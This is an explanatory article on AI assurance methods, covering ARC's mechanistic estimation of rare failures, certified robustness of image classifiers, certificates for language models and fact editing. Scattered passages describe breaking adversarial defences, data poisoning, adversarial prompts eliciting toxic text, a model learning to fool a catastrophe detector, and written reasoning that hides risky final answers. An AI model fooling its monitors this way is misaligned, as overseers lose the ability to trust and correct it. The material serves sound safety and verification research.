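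Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, imagine a second program, a catastrophe detector, that marks each of the model's outputs as 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The average mark over all inputs is the probability of catastrophe. The usual way to measure it is sampling, running the model on random inputs and counting the failures. A mechanistic estimator instead calculates the average from the weights, using an explanation of the network's structure. Only an algorithm has to use this explanation, so it could be as long and unreadable as the network itself.

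### Two rare events

Suppose the bank's model leaks an account number exactly when two internal events happen on the same e-mail: the neurons that detect account numbers miss one, and the model quotes the customer's e-mail in full. Each event happens on 3 e-mails in 100,000. If they are independent, the probability of a leak is 0.00003 × 0.00003, or 9 in 10 billion. A million test runs would almost surely not produce a leak. But each event would occur about 30 times in those runs, so the bank's engineers could estimate the two probabilities and multiply them. Neyman and colleagues give a similar example with three independent one-in-a-million events, where about 3 million samples replace 10^18.

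Multiplying is correct only if the events are independent. In general:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

The last term is the covariance, which here measures how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance. For example, an unusual e-mail format might cause both events. An explanation that describes A and B correctly but omits their common cause would still be badly wrong about leaks.

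| How often B occurs when A does | Probability of a leak | Compared with the estimate | Chance that a million runs show no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 (independent) | 9 in 10 billion | the same | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 3 in 10 million | 333 times higher | 74% |
| Always | 3 in 100,000 | about 33,000 times higher | almost zero |

If the events always occur together, testing quickly reveals the mistake, because a million runs would contain about 30 leaks. The case in the middle row is more worrying because the estimate is too low by a factor of 333, yet a million runs could easily contain no leaks.

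The engineers could look for the missing link in other ways. They could collect 1,000 e-mails on which A occurs and count how many also show B, expecting about 10 in the middle case and 0.03 if the events were independent. They could also use activation patching to force A and see whether B becomes more frequent, although this would miss a common cause. Or they could trace which earlier neurons influence both events. But they would first have to suspect this particular pair, and a network with a million internal events has about 500 billion pairs.

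By default, ARC treats quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Paul Christiano and two colleagues called this the *presumption of independence* in 2022. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Mike Winer accepts that arguments that rely on this presumption can be wrong. ARC claims that whenever one fails, a better argument exists that explains the failure, and the estimator can use it to correct the estimate.

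Someone who knows only that A and B each have probability 3 in 100,000 can prove only that leaks are no more frequent than 3 in 100,000, because A and B might always occur together. The estimate of 9 in 10 billion is lower only because it assumes that A and B are independent. If the bank relies on that estimate, independence is a premise of its guarantee.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, concerns how accurate such estimates can be. Let M be the design of a network, θ its weights and ε a tolerance for error. Neyman and colleagues conjecture that every design M has an estimator G with the following property. For any weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most proportional in length to θ, such that for every ε:

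- G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- G's squared error, averaged over random questions about the network, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output.
- G is mechanistic.

ARC also calls π "advice". The variance measures how much the output differs across inputs. The first two conditions match what sampling achieves, since averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. If ε is 0.01, for example, G has as much time as 10,000 runs take and must be at least as accurate as their average.

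The second condition refers to random questions because π could otherwise contain the answer. In the formal statement, the network's input has two parts, a context c and a random part x. G has to estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen c. For a chess-playing network, c might be a starting position and x the opponent's random choices. The same explanation π has to work for all the positions, and it is too short to list an answer for each.

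ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, a mechanistic estimator never assumes that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. Neyman and colleagues give the example of a network whose explanation suggests an average output of 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. With 2^30 possible inputs (about a billion), the mechanistic estimate is 100/2^30, or about 1 in 10 million, because nothing in the explanation connects the 100 inputs with the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator can't give the right answer without it.

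If an output of 1 meant a catastrophe, this estimator would put the risk at 1 in 10 million even after all of 100 runs had ended in catastrophe. Anyone using such an estimate should also count failures directly.

The estimator does not have to check that π is true. One reason Neyman and colleagues give is that some true facts have no short proof. For example, training might have tried many random networks and kept one with an unusually high average output. An algorithm that observed the training could report this but could not give a short proof of it. Allowing the estimator to check such claims would multiply its running time by the number of weights, which Neyman and colleagues expect would make it too slow.

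A wrong π can make the estimated risk too low, and the calculation may show no sign of it. In compact proofs, a wrong explanation can only lower the proved accuracy. ARC's safeguard is a version of the principle called "train and explain", in which a second algorithm builds π while the network trains and takes about as long as the training. The resulting estimates should be accurate on average over the random choices made in training. That would be good evidence about a typical network trained this way, but a particular network could still be an exception.

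A user could test the explanation π on ordinary questions that sampling can answer. If π yields correct answers to thousands of them, it deserves some trust, but it might still omit the link between A and B. The question of catastrophic failure is also not chosen at random. In 2026, Christiano replied to criticism by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. He acknowledged that a very specific question may require additional advice about as long as the question.

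Matching the accuracy of random sampling would be of little use for rare failures. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that when an event is very rare, a guess of zero has a tiny squared error. If the true probability is 9 in 10 billion, the expected squared error of a million samples is about 9 × 10^−16. Guessing zero without looking at the network gives about 8 × 10^−19, which is over 1,000 times better. ARC hopes that an estimator that can match sampling on every network will do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

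### Networks with random weights

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks than on trained ones. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a function such as ReLU. They estimated each network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

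Some averages are easy to calculate without samples. If the number entering a ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average result is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The researchers' method, cumulant propagation, extends this kind of calculation to whole networks. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The method works as follows:

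1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. Use the weights to calculate how multiplication by the matrix changes them.
3. Approximate how ReLU changes them, ignoring most cumulants above a chosen order.
4. Repeat for each layer, and take the first-order cumulants of the output as the estimate.

If the method kept only averages, it would repeat the bank engineers' mistake of ignoring the covariance of A and B. In a wide random network, ignoring the higher orders does little harm, since any two neurons are usually only weakly related. The exceptions are terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, which don't shrink as the network gets wider. The researchers found this problem through mathematical analysis and made two adjustments to deal with it. Without the adjustments, the error stopped falling with width, which they confirmed by measuring the true averages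 with about 17 billion samples.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, their best method reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10–100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, notes that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice because ARC has not optimised the code.

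The researchers also tested the method on rare events. They changed the network's last step to output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the value exceeds 3. They allowed the method about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would need. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The mechanistic estimates had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, or roughly 2 in a million. They still beat the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

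This is evidence that a network's weights can be used to estimate how often events occur when they are too rare to sample on the same budget. However, the researchers knew the exact input distribution, and the "failure" was just a large number.

### Why trained networks are harder

Hilton compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so a method that could handle the starting point and each step of training would also work for the finished network. ARC has solved part of the base case. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* that the estimator needs no explanation for a random network, because the network has no learned structure. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and an explanation would then have to identify them.

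Wu, Lecomte and colleagues saw a possible sign of this difficulty when they trained a small network to imitate a random one. They estimated the difference between the two networks from the weights, instead of measuring it on samples, and adjusted the small network to reduce the estimate. The small network learned, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the small network's weights became less random.

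Failure rates can be difficult to estimate from the weights of even tiny trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The researchers mostly studied networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 weights and lists of two numbers, they used only a handful of operations to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. For a network with 32 weights, their method was about as efficient as sampling.

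The researchers have not yet used a network's weights to produce an estimate of its accuracy that can compete with running it, for a network with 432 weights that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC says such an estimate would be a major breakthrough. The researchers worked out what several of the network's 16 neurons do. One, for instance, tracks approximately the largest number so far, leaving out the latest. They used these ideas to design a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the original network's other neurons have denser connections, and the small errors in the researchers' descriptions add up. Their explanation is incomplete, but it has not been refuted.

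Hilton reported in the 2025 talk that, on small language models of one to four layers, methods using the models' internals beat simple sampling, but more sophisticated methods that ignore the internals did better still. One of these is importance sampling, which chooses inputs more likely to cause the rare event and then corrects the estimate for that choice. For now, anyone estimating the probability of a rare failure in a language model may do better without a mechanistic explanation.

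### The stronger conjecture

Because "mechanistic" has no definition, it is hard to have a computer search for mechanistic estimators. ARC spent about six months on a stronger conjecture that might have supplied a formal substitute for a definition. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported on 4 December that the conjecture had failed (*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, 2026).

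ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite cumulative squared error, which is the total of its squared errors as its budget grows. Sampling has an infinite total, because its squared error after m runs is proportional to 1/m and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. That sum grows slowly, reaching only about 14 after a million terms, so the conjectured estimator would be strictly better than sampling, but only by a small, logarithmic factor.

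ARC found such estimators for several problems, including the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, the result of combining random tensors (multidimensional arrays of numbers), and the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations. The covariance result holds even in the worst case.

An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample during a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC. ARC verified it in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how often an estimator looks up values. ARC thinks the main version, which counts computing time, is very likely false too, but fully disproving it may require the extra assumption that certain problems are hard to compute.

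The counterexample shows that the small improvement over sampling isn't always possible. The matching sampling principle remains open, because it requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling. The results on random networks also still hold, since they don't depend on the stronger conjecture. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues see the counterexample as a small reason to doubt the principle and a setback for the hope of expressing it in simple formal terms. Finite cumulative error was already an imperfect substitute for "mechanistic", because some methods that only spread their samples evenly often achieve it too. ARC now considers the work a strategic mistake, mainly because ARC could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem.

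### From estimates to training

ARC ultimately wants to use the estimates to change models. Winer describes the intended process in four steps:

1. Monitor training to detect structure as it forms in the network.
2. Convert that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to reduce the estimate.

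A failure that occurs once in a billion inputs may never appear during ordinary training, in which case the model can't learn to avoid it. Estimating the failure's probability from the weights could provide a training signal without any examples of the failure.

Training a network to lower its estimated risk also makes the estimator's omissions more dangerous. Suppose a failure requires both A and B, which always occur together, but the estimator treats them as independent. If training makes each event ten times rarer, the estimated risk falls by a factor of 100 while the true risk falls by only a factor of 10. Training could also favour changes that make failures depend on links the estimator ignores. Winer therefore requires the estimator to be robust to this kind of pressure.

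ARC has not carried out the first two steps for any realistic network. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying structure and turning it into advice, and that continued failure to find one "will be a huge red flag". ARC wants to observe the structure as it forms during training, because it may not be possible to find it afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless.

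The third step requires a description of real inputs, such as the messages people send to a chatbot. Analysing the weights cannot reveal how often people ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples because training may have shaped the model, but not the world, to look good to the model's developers. In the bank's case, the link between A and B might come from how customers write rather than from the model, and the estimate would then be wrong even if the explanation of the network were perfect.

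The catastrophe detector is another weak point, because a model more capable than the detector could learn to fool it. ARC proposes flagging outputs that look good for unusual reasons, but Winer admits he can't explain how this would work and suspects nobody else at ARC can either. ARC has also spent little time recently on what a model should be trained to do once the estimates are available.

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding these explanations is practical, which he gives less than a 50% chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant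 probability that ARC will find out within 6–12 months.

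## Certified image classifiers and defences that rested on an explanation

ARC's estimators need an explanation of each trained network, and ARC can't yet supply one. For image classifiers, researchers can already give some guarantees without any explanation. They developed these methods to deal with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. A typical guarantee is that the classifier will give the same answer for an image and every altered version within a fixed distance of it. Earlier defences had mostly relied on tests and on an account of why the defence should work. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many of these defences.

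### Nine defences from 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker who knows the network's weights, and none came with a proof.

Several defences came with an explanation of adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding was based on the theory that adversarial examples exist because networks respond largely linearly to their inputs. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros to break this linearity. PixelDefend was based on the theory that adversarial examples mostly lie where natural images are rare, so it moves each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. Defense-GAN uses almost the same idea with a different image generator.

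Tests seemed to confirm these accounts. PixelDefend's developers reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, such tests search for harmful changes by following the gradient, which measures how small changes to the image affect the network's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless for this purpose, some unintentionally, so the tests missed harmful changes that still existed. When Athalye and colleagues used tests that allowed for this, six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed partially. PixelDefend's accuracy fell to 9%, and that of four others fell to 0%.

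The explanation was the main reason to think that defences like these would work beyond the attacks tested. A test shows that particular attacks fail, whereas a theory of why adversarial examples exist seems to cover untried attacks too. The misclassified images that Athalye and colleagues found were rebutting defeaters for the guarantees, meaning direct evidence against them, whatever their effect on the theories.

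Defense-GAN kept some of its robustness even though the theory behind it failed. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that its own generator can produce, which contradicts that theory. By their analysis, a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have had 0% accuracy under attack. The real version was the only defence that failed just partially, keeping 55% accuracy because flaws in its implementation interfered with the attack.

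The two remaining defences were forms of adversarial training, in which developers train the network on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly. This requires no theory of why such examples exist. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove either defence's claims. The stronger of the two kept 47% accuracy with changes of up to 0.031, though only against known attacks. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy from about 50% to 30%.

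Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient obfuscation. One is that an attack sometimes fails even when it can change the image without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, so a test that shows it failing is faulty. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, although the list misses some cases.

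### Certifying an answer by adding noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one whose answers come with a certificate. In the version that Cohen and colleagues analysed, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of an image and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run f on the noisy copies. The most common answer is the new classifier's answer.
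3. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p on the probability that f gives this answer on a noisy copy.
4. If p is above 0.5, certify the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the fraction of the area under a bell curve to the left of the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. If p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The new classifier gives the same answer for every image within 0.64 of the original, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values.

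To see why, suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d. The noisy copies now come from a cloud with a different centre, but the two clouds overlap. Because f gives the top answer on 90% of the first cloud, it must also give that answer on much of the second, unless d is large. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case. Among all possible classifiers that give the top answer with probability p on the first cloud, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. On the second cloud, it gives the top answer with probability

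Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

With the numbers above, a move of 0.3 lowers the worst-case classifier's probability from 0.9 to about 0.75, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 0.5, which is no longer a majority. For every other classifier, the probability stays at least as high. The theorem therefore holds for any f, including a network of any size and design, and p is the only fact about f that enters the formula. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because the worst-case classifier would change its answer just beyond R.

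They suggest an intuitive explanation, that large random noise drowns out the attacker's small change. Some of the defences that failed in 2018 also added randomness based on an intuition, but here the theorem would still hold if the intuition were wrong.

The third step can introduce error because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to choose the answer and another 100,000 to estimate p, and took a lower limit that is correct with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies give the top answer, this limit is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63. For each image, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure certifies too large a radius. The sample size also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p is slightly below 1, so with σ = 0.5 the radius can't exceed about 1.9.

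The table gives results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An image counts as certified only if the classifier also labels it correctly.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. Developers have to train f on noisy images, because otherwise p is usually low. A poor choice of noise level or training method makes the guarantee weaker but not false, as with compact proofs. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that certifies it and then deploys f has no guarantee.

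### Calculating bounds from the weights

Bound propagation certifies the original network. It starts with the range of allowed inputs and calculates a range for each neuron in turn, ending with the output. The following example extends one from Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Two neurons calculate

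h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and a third calculates the margin by which the right answer beats the wrong one:

m = 3.5 − h₁ − h₂

The network is right as long as the margin m is positive. The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₂. These bounds allow a margin as low as 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5, so they don't prove that the network is right. The true minimum is 1.5. For h₁ to reach 2, both inputs must be 1, and then h₂ is 0. The method misses this because it ignores that the two neurons share their inputs.

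There are two ways to do better:

- *Linear bounds* keep track of the shared inputs. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(y) is never above the straight line y/2 + 1. So h₁ + h₂ is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which simplifies to x₁ + 2 and is at most 3. The margin is therefore at least 0.5.
- *Branch and bound* splits the range of inputs and checks each part. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, then x₁ − x₂ is at most 1, so h₂ is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.5. The same holds for the other half, with h₁ and h₂ exchanged.

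Either way, the calculation proves that the network is right on every allowed input, and nobody has to know what h₁ and h₂ detect. In compact proofs an explanation helps people find the proof, but here a general program finds it without one.

With enough splitting, the program can settle any such question about a ReLU network, but the number of parts can grow exponentially. Without splitting, it runs faster but may not find an answer. Errors also grow with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some linear bounds with the simplest kind in networks with 256 neurons per layer. The change made almost no difference with two layers but shifted the limits on the output by up to about 6 with four layers and nearly 800 with six.

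### The largest certified networks

Researchers compare these programs, called verifiers, at an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 verifiers. In each test, a verifier received a network, a range of inputs and a property, and had to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tests in the main part of the competition, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

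The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the test set, some allowing changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image. The competition's two image transformers were far smaller, with about 70,000 weights each after their designers had made them shallower and replaced a component. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties for them.

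Eighteen properties of VGG-16 give little idea of how often its answers can be certified. More informative figures exist for a set of networks that Kaulen trained specifically to make certification easier, because α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 images for each. One network classified 83.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified that 66.0% of the images were classified correctly and would remain so under any change of up to 2/255 per colour value. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. In the 2018 tests, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under changes of that size. The networks differ, but the comparison suggests that requiring a proof still lowers accuracy considerably.

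### How certificates fail

A certificate often covers only a narrow range of changes. An ImageNet classifier typically receives 150,528 colour values per image. Making every value brighter by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, moves the image by a distance of √150,528/255, or about 1.5, which is outside the radius of 0.64 from the earlier example. A limit of 2/255 on each value covers this change but excludes a small sticker that alters a few hundred values a lot. The paper label that made CLIP misclassify an apple would be outside both limits. Some tests in the 2026 competition concern a robot's camera, which is closer to real use, but the movements they allow are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

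Rounding could also make a network give the wrong answer on a particular machine if its proved margin is tiny. Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round at every step, and the result can depend on the order in which a machine adds the numbers. Previous competitions let counterexamples fall slightly outside the stated limits, so one verifier could prove a property and another could "refute" it, with both right under the rules. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment, and a counterexample slightly outside the limits could no longer overturn a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on borderline cases still depends on how a particular program does the arithmetic.

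Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. They may have missed others. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. Under the rules, a reported proof counts as correct unless another verifier finds a counterexample. But the designers of this test had already removed most images for which they could find counterexamples, so a mistake would probably go unnoticed. The organisers want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that an independent program can check.

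A correct proof may not establish the property people want. A certificate that an answer will not change can apply to a wrong answer. If a classifier confidently calls a wolf a husky, that mistake may have a large certified radius. In one of the competition's object-detection tests, a network passes if at least one of its boxes still has the right label, even if that box is in the wrong place.

The gap is especially clear in safeNLP, a test that uses two small networks that sort sentences for chatbots, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn each rewording into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier has to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The best verifiers settled all 1,080 cases, with 418 proofs and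 662 counterexamples. But a proof doesn't cover wordings outside the box, which users may still choose, and a counterexample may be a point that doesn't correspond to any sentence.

### Certificates for language models

Checking every possible text is infeasible, as the results on small networks already showed. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) adds that a verifier that observes only inputs and outputs may, in the worst case, need as many runs as there are texts. Recent work therefore certifies narrower claims.

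Some work applies the image methods to text. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, certify that replacing words with synonyms does not change a model's output, for uses such as detecting toxic text. *CluCERT* (2025) uses a form of smoothing to certify that a classification stays the same when up to a given number of words change. Both methods apply to text classification. Certifying how models generate text and follow instructions remains largely out of reach, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle both images and text.

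*BlockCert* (2025) divides TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, into blocks and measures how closely a simplified version of each block matches the original. A computer-checked theorem gives a limit on the total error, based on a limit on each block's error and assumptions about how much each block can magnify a difference. The limits on each block's error come from recorded inputs, so the result is not a guarantee for all inputs, as the paper acknowledges.

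Another method protects against tampering with the training data. Developers divide the data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. Changing one training example affects only one model, so it can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, no k changes can alter the result. A lead of 60 votes to 39, for example, is safe from any 10 changes. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends this method to generated text. It certifies that an attacker can't bring about a particular harmful output, rather than that the wording stays the same, because many different wordings are harmless. Like smoothing, the method works for any kind of model.

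*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) certifies the responses of ordinary language models with 4 to 70 billion weights. A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a given prompt, BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a separate program checks each finished response for violations. If the responses that passed have a total probability of 0.60, those that failed have 0.15, and those still unexplored have 0.25, then the probability of an acceptable response must lie between 0.60 and 0.85. These limits are certain and don't depend on how the model works.

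Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below 0.9, and safe otherwise. They tested 300 prompts built from adversarial instructions that might elicit toxic text. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER certified 279 prompts as risky and one as safe. Random sampling with the same budget certified only 34 as risky. For Qwen3-4B, BEAVER certified 54 as risky and 142 as safe, and left the rest undecided.

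"Safe" here allows up to a 10% chance of a violation, which the bank would hardly accept for account numbers. The certificates also cover only the tested prompts and responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, depending on the task. Longer responses soon take too much computation, because the tree grows with every token. The check for toxic text is itself a trained classifier and may be wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues note that harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so every certificate is relative to the chosen check. This would be less of a problem for the bank, because a program can easily search a draft for account numbers.

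BEAVER can also test one kind of explanation, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. People often judge a model's safety by reading this reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues selected cases in which two such models had drafted code in their reasoning that passed a security check, and calculated limits on the probability that the final answer would pass too. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, BEAVER certified the answer as risky, although the reasoning had shown no problem.

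## Editing and removing facts in language models

Certificates for language models cover only a few prompts at a time, but developers often want broader assurance about how a model will treat a subject. They may want to correct an outdated fact without retraining the whole model, or stop the model from answering questions about dangerous biology. Some of the best-known methods for doing this rely on a theory of where the model stores its knowledge. Developers then claim the changed model will give the new answer, or no useful answer, and otherwise behave as before.

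### Tracing and editing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how models complete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", where the right answer is Seattle. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. To find out which parts supply the answer, the researchers used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching that compares three runs:

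1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model loses track of what the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put the clean activations back at one token and layer.

If the right answer becomes likely again in the third run, the restored activations carry information about the fact. A common measure of this is the fraction of the lost probability that returns:

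effect = (P restored − P corrupted) / (P clean − P corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring some activations raised the probability to 46.2%, the effect of those activations would be 0.5.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activations at the last token of the subject (here, the end of "Needle") recovered 8.7 of those points. The MLPs contributed much more at this token than attention did. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recognise the subject and recall its properties, and that attention later copies the relevant property to the end of the sentence.

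They tested this theory with an editing method called ROME, which treats a weight matrix W in one MLP as a memory. When the matrix receives a "key" k that represents the subject, it returns a "value" Wk that represents what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

1. Record the key at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several short texts that end with the name.
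2. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output, while changing as little as possible how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with a new matrix W′ that returns v for the key k:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), with u = C⁻¹k

C is a table of statistics about the keys that occur in ordinary text, which ROME uses to limit the edit's effect on other memories. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. For another subject with key q, the output changes by uᵀq/uᵀk times (v − Wk). The edit has no effect on that subject if this fraction is 0, but a fraction of 0.3 applies 30% of the change, which may be enough to make the model place a neighbouring landmark in Paris too.

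On CounterFact, a test set of false facts, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. It did the same for 99.1% of rephrased questions. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, the edited model preferred the old answer in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact) inserted the fact equally well, but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 10.3%.

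### Whether the traced location matters

Meng and colleagues took the edits as confirmation of their theory because, averaged over many facts, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the strongest effects. Hase and colleagues asked whether this match also holds for individual facts. Tracing places many facts outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 16–20 of GPT-J. If the traced location matters, edits in the usual layers should work less well for those facts.

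The researchers selected 652 facts that GPT-J could reproduce, traced each one through the layers, then edited it separately at nine layers, starting from the original model each time. They measured success by how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well where tracing had found more information. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

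Edits at layer 6 scored 99% on average, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues found that tracing still predicted little when they scored the edits on rephrased questions and on similar subjects, and when they used another model, another dataset and other editing methods. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing a fact's location would seem most useful. Across all these tasks, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most in an artificial task that copied the set-up of tracing, including its noise, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

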